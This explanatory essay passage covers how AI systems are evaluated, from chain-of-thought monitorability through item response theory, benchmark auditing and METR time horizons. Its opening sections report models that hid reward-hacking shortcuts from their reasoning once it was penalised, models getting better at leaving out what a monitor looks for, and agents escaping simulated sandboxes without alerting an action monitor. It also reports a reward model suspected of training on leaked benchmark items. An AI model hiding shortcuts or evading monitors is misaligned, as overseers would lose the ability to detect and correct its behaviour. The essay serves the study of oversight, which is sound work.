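Google once applied such a penalty by accident, in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as extracted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that words related to reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

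If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. One who read the reasoning closely would still have found most of the shortcuts, though a smaller share than before.

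Google had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. It is still a single small run, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

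Leaving the reasoning out of the score may not fully protect it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways the reasoning can become less informative. One is that the same network writes both the reasoning and the final answer, so training that makes the answers more guarded can also affect the reasoning. Another, which the paper investigates, is a reward that doesn't match what the developers wanted.

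Some ways of scoring reasoning could also make it more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for making the model's output easier to predict. The reward uses no monitor, so the model can't raise its score by learning what a monitor overlooks. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning they had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But reasoning can predict an answer without giving the true reason for it, as the reasoning about the cosine would have predicted the answer 4.

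### Solving problems without writing

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that reading written reasoning was an imperfect but valuable way to catch misbehaviour, and one that developers could easily lose. Their main reason for trusting it was the design of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it writes something. To do a longer chain of calculations, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. They therefore expected the most dangerous tasks, which need long planning, to leave traces in the text.

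This argument applies only to tasks that a model can't do without writing, and there are now fewer of those. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, describes which mathematics problems models can solve without written working. The best of the models tested earlier could solve problems that take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take about 40 minutes. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) had reported that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

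OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes to the network's design have the same effect. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is when it predicts text, which it learns to do before any other training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. One possible design change is to pass the text through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more calculation before the model writes anything. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) says GPT-6 Astra reportedly does this.

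A model could also write at length while leaving out what a monitor is looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at this even when told to do it. By December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that newer models were better at it. The ability to hide something on request doesn't show that a model does so unasked. OpenAI also calls both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, although it expects them to make future models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, found that some properties monitors rely on were weakening faster than they had expected.

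An evaluator can learn less from short or innocent-looking reasoning than in 2025. If a model can do work that takes a student 40 minutes without writing out any steps, it can also take a shortcut that doesn't appear in its written reasoning.

### Checking the actions instead

Evaluators can avoid the question of faithfulness by scoring only what the agent did, as *GroundEval* does. Some of its questions ask what a person could have known at a certain time, such as whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on March 5 that a customer was likely to leave, given the files she had access to. An agent might answer yes because it found a report dated March 12. The customer was likely to leave, but Morgan couldn't have read the report by then. The log shows which files the agent opened and when each was written, so a program can detect the mistake.

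For these questions, the answer counts for 40 percent of the default score and the evidence path for 60 percent, so an agent that gets the answer right by an entirely invalid path scores 0.4. The method covers only rules that someone can state in terms of files, dates and permissions. It can show that the agent opened the right document, but not that the agent relied on it, since the agent might have guessed the answer from its training and opened the document afterwards.

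Watching actions is also a weaker safeguard against an agent that tries to avoid detection. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments meant to limit what a program can reach. In the weaker sandboxes, recent models escaped more often than earlier ones without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

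### Reading the network

The study of the sum 36 + 59 examined the model's computation more directly than a transcript can. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It works on a simplified copy of the network and misses part of the computation. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse, so tracing a whole trajectory this way would be impractical.

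A probe takes less computation, so it can run on every step of a trajectory. To build one, researchers record the network's internal values on examples they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, and high accuracy on the labelled examples doesn't guarantee that it is detecting dishonesty rather than something that accompanied it, such as a certain topic.

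Both methods depend on networks representing things in ways that people can interpret. AISI warns that this may not last as developers change their designs, and that neither may written reasoning or models' limited ability to manipulate tests. Using several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one, though a single design change could weaken more than one kind.

### Coding the steps against outside criteria

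Researchers who study test-takers decide in advance which operations a problem should require, then code what a person says in a think-aloud recording against that list. They don't usually accept the recording as a true account of the person's thinking. *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction* (Zhang, Jin and Xue, 2026) applied this approach to four language models. A Q-matrix is a table showing which skills each test question requires. Experts normally fill it in and rarely record their reasons.

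The models solved fraction problems and labelled each step with one of four skills, or as "other". The problem 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 needs all four:

1. Borrow from the whole number: 4 4/12 becomes 3 16/12.
2. Separate the whole numbers from the fractions.
3. Subtract, which leaves 1 9/12.
4. Simplify to 1 3/4.

On ten variations of this problem, three of the models got every answer right and labelled all four skills every time. The fourth, GPT-4o mini, got only five right but labelled all four skills in eight, so it could name the right operations for problems it failed to solve. On other problems that needed no borrowing, all four models usually didn't claim to have borrowed, so they weren't listing every skill regardless of the problem.

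The steps also showed differences that were not visible in the answers. GPT-4o mini subtracted first, got a negative fraction and then borrowed, while the others borrowed at the start. In the two problems where it seemed to have left out a skill, it had performed the operation but mislabeled it.

On 11 questions from an established test, the tables built from the models' steps matched the experts' table on 81 percent of entries, compared with 88 percent when the models filled in the table directly without solving anything. The step-based tables were also less stable. Over 100 repetitions, about 41 percent of their entries changed at least once, compared with 25 percent for the direct method. Wrong answers can't explain this, since three of the models answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly.

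A model that disagreed with the experts wasn't always wrong. The experts had classified questions by type, and some questions could be solved without a skill that their type normally requires. Two statistical checks, based on the answers of 536 people, also suggested removing three entries from the experts' table. The prompt also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues removed the rules for labelling steps from one model's prompt, most of the affected entries changed. An evaluator who used only one run and one prompt could easily mistake such effects for facts about how the model solves problems.

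The models labelled their own steps, and nobody coded the steps independently. The method also examines only text, so it can show that a written solution contains a borrowing step but not that the network borrowed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would get full marks for carrying the 1, even though the model didn't add the numbers that way.

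## Estimating a model's ability and a question's difficulty together

Reading through a model's work is slow, and most evaluations still report only the percentage of items it got right. That percentage depends on the items as well as the model. If one model gets 80 percent on school word problems and another gets 40 percent on Olympiad problems, we can't tell from those scores which is better at mathematics. Two models can also get the same score on a test by solving different problems, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out.

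Item response theory estimates test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties together from the same table of right and wrong answers. Psychologists and test developers have worked on such methods for human exams since the 1950s. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluators should adopt these methods.

### The two-parameter curve

The most common version gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

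P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, which is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is 50 percent.
- a is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply that chance rises with ability.

Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Analysts often set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of the models used to fit the curve.

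For two items of difficulty 0, the curve gives these chances of a right answer:

| | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 1** | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| **a = 2** | 12% | 50% | 88% |

The second item separates the weak model from the strong one much better. Item information measures how much an item helps to pin down an ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

When θ = b, P is 0.5, so the item with a = 1 has information of 0.25 and the item with a = 2 has information of 1. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25, which takes 25 items with a = 2 or 100 items with a = 1.

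This advantage disappears when an item is much too easy or much too hard for the test-taker. If the test-taker's ability is 2 above the difficulty, the steeper item has information of only 0.07 and the less steep one 0.10, because almost any competent model will get the steeper one right.

Discrimination also determines how much each right answer counts. Suppose two models each get a different one of the two items in the table right. The model that got the more discriminating item right has an estimated ability of about 0.42, and the other −0.42, although both scored 50 percent. When all models answer the same items, a right answer to a hard item counts for more only if that item also discriminates better. Difficulty matters when models have answered different items.

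In practice, nobody knows the abilities or the item values beforehand. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, start from rough values for both. They then alternate between improving the ability estimates with the item values held fixed and improving the item estimates with the abilities held fixed, until the estimates stop changing much. On questions about government and politics, models with similar average scores fell into separate bands of estimated ability. One band consisted mostly of models derived from those of the French company Mistral, so the estimates showed a difference between model families that the average scores did not.

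Other versions of the curve add parameters. A third parameter can raise the bottom of the curve from 0 to 0.25 for four-option questions, because a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. METR fits a similar curve to estimate time horizons, with task length as the measure of difficulty.

If the curve fits the data exactly, the estimated ability should be the same whichever questions the test-taker answered, apart from sampling error. The glossary of the statistics program Stata includes this condition of exact fit, which real benchmarks meet only approximately.

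### Choosing the next question

An adaptive test gives each test-taker the items that are most informative about her. Exams such as the GRE, for admission to graduate school, have worked this way for years. For a language model, the procedure is:

1. Fit the curve to the answers of many earlier models, which gives every item a difficulty and a discrimination.
2. Start with a guess at the new model's ability, such as the average.
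3. Ask the item with the most information at that ability.
4. Mark the answer and estimate the ability again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the remaining items until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose the current ability estimate is 0 and two items remain. One has a = 1 and b = 0, giving information of 0.25. The other has a = 2 and b = 1, giving information of 0.42. The test selects the second item, even though it is harder than ideal. A right answer raises the estimate and usually leads to a harder item, while a wrong answer lowers it and usually leads to an easier one. The calculation also assumes a usual range of abilities, because otherwise an estimate based on one right answer would be infinite.

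Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the results of 102 models to fit the curves for six benchmarks. They then tested six other models at many points during their training. To check validity, they used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that measures a similar ability. The table gives the average error in rank:

| Items asked | Random items, percentage right | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive test |
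|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

An adaptive test of 50 items predicted ranks slightly better than the percentage right on 500 random items. Much of the improvement came from estimating ability instead of counting right answers, and with 500 items, choosing them adaptively made little further difference to the predictions. Adaptive choice did make scores much steadier during training. With 100 items, the measure of how much they fluctuated was 6.1, compared with 19.8 for random items.

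Earlier methods gave every model the same short list of items. The best known, tinyBenchmarks (2024), selected 100 of the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to estimate a model's score on the whole benchmark. Critics found that such lists made scores less steady. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this, with a figure of 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks, and attribute the problem to using the same items for weak and strong models.

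A fixed list of questions can still reproduce a benchmark's overall score closely. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris et al., 2025) used results from more than 5,000 models to reduce six benchmarks from a combined 28,632 items to less than 3 percent of that. The short version reproduced the score on each benchmark with an average error of 1.24 percentage points, and the combined score with an error of 0.58. However, if the full benchmark contains wrong answer keys, a short version that reproduces its score will also reproduce their effect on it.

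*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive testing of 172 models on 22 benchmarks. The adaptive tests came within 2 percent of the full results using 1 to 18 percent of the items. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 4,985 items, about 31 were enough for 95 percent reliability.

The number of items needed also changes as a model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once it reached a set precision, one model needed about 20 items early in its training and more than 80 halfway through. A fixed-length test would have used more items than necessary early on or too few halfway through.

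### Joining benchmarks on one scale

The research group Epoch AI applies the same curve to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind its Capabilities Index, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope. In the first fit, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts a score of 27 percent for GPT-4 and 75 percent for GPT-5.

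Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to place the benchmarks on a common scale. If some models were tested on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and others on the medium one and a hard one, the analyst can work out how much harder the hard benchmark is than the easy one, even if no model was tested on both. The analyst can then compare models released years apart, even when the older ones would score 0 on current benchmarks and the newer ones would score nearly 100 percent on old ones.

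The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. It requires at least four results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch fits all the data together, so adding results for other models can change a model's value.

Epoch AI treats a 10-point gain as equally impressive, in theory, anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a unit comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. The objection seems right, because an analyst could stretch the top of the scale, change the shape of the curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but progress would appear to speed up. The index is therefore better evidence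 of which model is ahead than of whether progress is accelerating.

Ho and colleagues used average scores because item-level results were missing for many benchmarks. This makes the weights somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would almost double its influence. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared collection of evaluation results in a common format, includes answers to individual items, which could allow a finer analysis.

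A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. The problem is worse when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, and a single number can't represent both patterns.

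*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four abilities: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. Together, these predicted held-back scores much better than a single ability did. However, only 6 percent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs gave different answers until the analysts required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new releases in a model family usually improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the forecast dates for AI overtaking them by months or years.

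### Finding faulty questions

Discrimination can be negative, meaning that better models are more likely to get the item wrong. One reading-comprehension item asked why demand for rentals had decreased, when the passage gave the reason that demand for higher-quality housing had *increased*. Zhuang and colleagues report that this item had the most negative discrimination of those examined in an earlier study, and the cause was an annotator's error.

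*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler signal, the correlation between each item and the rest of the benchmark. If all the answers depend on one ability, models that get one item right should also tend to do well on the others, so an item with a low or negative correlation may be faulty. Reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. In the worst benchmark, 84 percent of those items had clear faults.

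One GSM8K question asked for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that wrote the amount in the same format as the question's prices. In AIR-Bench, one prompt used slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher on that safety item than models that understood it.

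Faults like these can change a ranking. In their roadmap, Truong, Goodman and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second of eleven models, and its score from 80.9 to 94.6 percent, after the 8.8 percent of GSM8K items identified as faulty were removed. Removal alone can't explain this, because even if the model had got every removed item wrong, its new score would be 80.9 / 91.2, or 88.7 percent, which would put it seventh. Regrading some of the other items probably contributed.

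Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compared two explanations of models' answers to each item. As ability increases, the chance of agreeing with the answer key approaches 100 percent under the first explanation and zero under the second. If the second fits better, the key is probably wrong. For one such item, the answer marked correct was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

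Of the 200 items that looked most suspicious based on the answers of 114 models, 95 percent were labelled as having wrong answer keys. Ranking items by low discrimination alone gave 72.5 percent. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels for both figures after comparing several strong models' judgements, so the figures measure agreement with other models more than with human experts.

The same analysis can expose a suspicious model, because a capable model's answers should differ from the answer key where the key is wrong. On preference benchmarks, where the task is to pick the better reply, one reward model matched 78 percent of the wrong keys, while comparable models matched 38 percent. Its developers may have trained it on leaked items or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which from the answers.

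A question can have low discrimination without being faulty. Takayama and Shimizu estimated a discrimination of zero for 121 of the 270 high school mathematics questions in MMLU. Most of their data came from models that had to choose an option without first working out the answer, so many were probably guessing. A sound question can't separate good models from bad ones if none of them can answer it, so someone still has to read the question before discarding it.

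### Raters who are strict or lenient

When raters or model judges score the work, the result also depends on who did the scoring. The many-facet Rasch model, which the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch inspired, adds a severity for each rater. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries, comparing each level of the scale with the level above:

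ln(P(higher level) / P(lower level)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the rater's severity, δ the difficulty of the criterion, and τ the difficulty of that step up the scale. If θ is 1 and the other terms are 0, the rater chooses the higher of the two levels 73 percent of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 chooses it 50 percent of the time for the same summary. Severity can be estimated only if the raters score some of the same summaries, because otherwise a strict rater can't be told apart from one who happened to get poor summaries.

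*Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to ratings of hateful comments, explains that Rasch's followers expect the data to fit the equation. When items don't fit, other analysts might add a parameter, but Rasch's followers treat the poor fit as a reason to question the measurement.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve model judges mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, but all twelve had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation doesn't measure severity. Taking 200 points off every essay wouldn't change a judge's correlation, but it may fail most of the candidates.

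Severity also changed with each of the five model updates Sunkavalli examined, by as much as 133 points. A school that tracked its pupils' progress with an updated judge could mistake such a shift for a real decline. Having the same judge mark an essay several times made the score more stable but didn't correct the judge's severity.

Adjusting a judge's scores after comparing them with human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that this kind of adjustment can remove. In the worst case, the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark fell from 56 to 10 percent. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays and don't identify their markers, so they are an uncertain standard for how strict a judge should be. The 219-point spread between judges doesn't depend on the human scores.

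A severity correction shifts all of a judge's scores in the same direction, so it can't remove favouritism, such as o4-mini's preference for proofs by models from its own developer. If one judge marks every model, its severity has little effect on their ranking, but its favouritism can still change the order.

### Few, related and improving test-takers

Developers of human exams can test thousands of people, but benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models, many with similar designs and training data. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in the item values fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving the error takes four times as many models. Asking the same model again doesn't help, and a near copy of a model adds little. Truong, Tu and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations for finding faulty items.

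Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model by using the probability it assigned to the right option, where available, instead of only whether it chose that option. In simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 with right-or-wrong answers improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. The two kinds of data matched less well in practice, where the right-or-wrong records tended to give higher abilities for the 22 models that had both. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 gets 0.6 in the probability record and usually 1 in the right-or-wrong record. The method also can't get comparable probabilities from many models that reason before they answer.

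The calculations assume that, among models of equal ability, those that get one item right are no more likely to get another right. Several questions on the same passage can violate this assumption and make the test look more precise than it is. If 25 items with information of 1 each are really five sets of near copies, the true total information may be closer to 5 than 25, and the standard error closer to 0.45 than 0.2.

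The assumption of a single ability fits some subjects better than others. In the MMLU data, one underlying dimension accounted for 64 percent of the variation in answers to high school psychology questions but only 26 percent for abstract algebra. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate curve for each benchmark than from one curve for all six.

Leaked items do more damage in a short test because each answer counts for more. Adaptive tests also reuse the same highly discriminating items, and Hofmann and colleagues' test always began with the same one. A developer who knew the item values could concentrate on the questions most likely to come up. But their test largely avoided faulty items. A question with a wrong answer key appeared about once in 100 tests of 100 items, whereas most tests with randomly selected items included one.

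Ability is hardest to estimate for the most capable models. If none of the earlier models solved certain items, the fit gives those items practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches these items, but their estimated difficulties don't show which are harder. Ho and colleagues found a related problem with new benchmarks, whose difficulty they probably overestimated because few models had yet scored well.

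A model needs a much longer test if its ability is far above the difficulty of the available items. If its ability is 2 above the difficulty of every item and each item has a = 2, a standard error of 0.2 requires about 354 items, compared with 25 if the items' difficulty equals the model's ability. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regularly refitting the curves with new models' results. Some of the strongest models must therefore answer all the hardest items before evaluators can rely on a short test for later models.

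## Scales tied to human working time and to task demands

An estimated ability of 1.6 shows where a model stands among the others in the analysis, but not whether it could fix a bug that takes a programmer an hour. Analysts can give the scale meaning by tying it to something outside the test. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the Lexile framework for reading as an earlier example.

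METR measures models' abilities by how long skilled people need for a task. ADeLe, a method from researchers at Cambridge, Princeton, Microsoft and elsewhere, measures them against written descriptions of what a task demands.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the 50 percent time horizon. The January 2026 version of the test has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

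METR measures how long a task takes people by paying professionals to complete it as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one slow person less influence than the ordinary average would. If two people take 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours and the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR lacked valid timings and used an expert's estimate.

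METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that accounting for these attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

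p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the chance that the model succeeds.
- t is the human time for the task.
- h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.
- β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

This is the S-shaped curve of item response theory with two changes. Human time replaces the estimated difficulty, and the slope varies by model instead of by item. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is 0.5. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's results most likely, giving less weight to each task from a large family.

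The same curve gives the length of task at which the model should succeed 80 percent of the time:

0.8 = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so e^(−x) = 1/4 and x = log 4
β(log h − log t) = log 4
t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If the 50 percent horizon h is 12 hours and the slope β is 0.6, then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1, and the 80 percent horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon would be 3 hours, so two models with the same 50 percent horizon can differ a lot in which tasks they complete reliably.

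The formula gives a horizon of about 20 seconds for 99 percent success. METR doesn't report such figures because it would need about 300 highly varied tasks at each length to measure them. Almost all of those tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2 percent were broken, every model would have a 99 percent horizon of zero.

### What the hours refer to

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long a model can work alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model can't reach a long horizon by repeating short tasks, because METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

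A model with a 50 percent chance of success at a given task length may still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier tasks. An employer therefore can't assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do an employee's day of work.

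### Why long horizons are hard to measure

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks that the model regularly fails. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks take 16 hours or more. This shortage of long tasks helps explain why METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

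In March 2026, METR tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on its own choices:

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 hours |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Human times corrected for random error | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour result is odd because METR had improved the model's record, yet its 50 percent horizon fell. A few failures on very easy tasks make the usual curve slope gently, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50 percent at a shorter task length. The 80 percent horizon, by contrast, nearly doubled, to over two hours.

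The correction for random error is the least certain. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the set are probably shorter than their estimated times, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. To correct for this, METR added extra error to the times, measured the effect on the horizon and extrapolated back to zero error. It couldn't rule out any correction between zero and 60 percent.

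The private-task result depends on a few tasks. Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on several public tasks that involve optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at this kind of work.

All these results lie within the original interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and one GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

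Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect any single horizon. If every task took half as long as METR believed, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation tried, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend could still be wrong if METR's stronger contractors took the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether they did.

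By June 2026, METR's tasks were too easy for the best models. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability.

On November 20, METR published results from a newer set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The new set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

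The models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a week therefore applies to work with a checkable result, and a model with that horizon may still be poor at deciding what work to do.

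### Estimating human time from models' answers

Timing people is expensive, and few experts will spend a week on a test task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to estimate human times from models' results instead. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They fitted the two-parameter curve of item response theory to models' results on METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. This gave every task a difficulty based only on which models solved it.
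2. They compared these difficulties with the human times for METR's tasks, and found that the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty.
3. They used this line to convert the difficulty of tasks in the other benchmarks into human time.

Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute task should take about 10 × 2.26³, or 115 minutes. The fitted line accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time.

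Liu and colleagues checked the method on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions that recorded how long the first team took to solve each one. The method's estimates were between half and twice the recorded time for 92.3 percent of the puzzles. When GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were asked to estimate the times from the puzzles' descriptions, they consistently guessed too high. The check covered only puzzles that at least one model had solved, because the difficulty of an unsolved puzzle can't be estimated reliably. It therefore left out the tasks for which evaluators most need a substitute for human timings.

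The fit of 81 percent is also partly due to the very wide range of lengths among METR's tasks. Models do better on one-second tasks than on eight-hour ones, and a straight line captures that difference even if it is poor at separating tasks of similar length. On Cybench, the fit was 45 percent.

Nguyen and Fithian modeled how task difficulty rises with human time, using the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and allowing the relationship to be nonlinear. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to a straight line. Their curve predicted held-out results better than a straight line did. A tenfold increase in a model's time horizon therefore doesn't always reflect the same improvement. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

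### The same data and several futures

Liu and colleagues found that horizons double about every six months, and they present this as independent support for METR's trend. It is only partly independent, because they set their scale using METR's human times and include METR's tasks in their data.

There is also a question about the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's results, up to and including GPT-5.2. All four describe the past about equally well. The table gives the average date at which each would bring the 50 percent horizon to one month and to 125 years, a threshold used in forecasts of fully automated programming:

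| Growth of ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, so the doubling time is constant | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which here speeds up | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, which speeds up more | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

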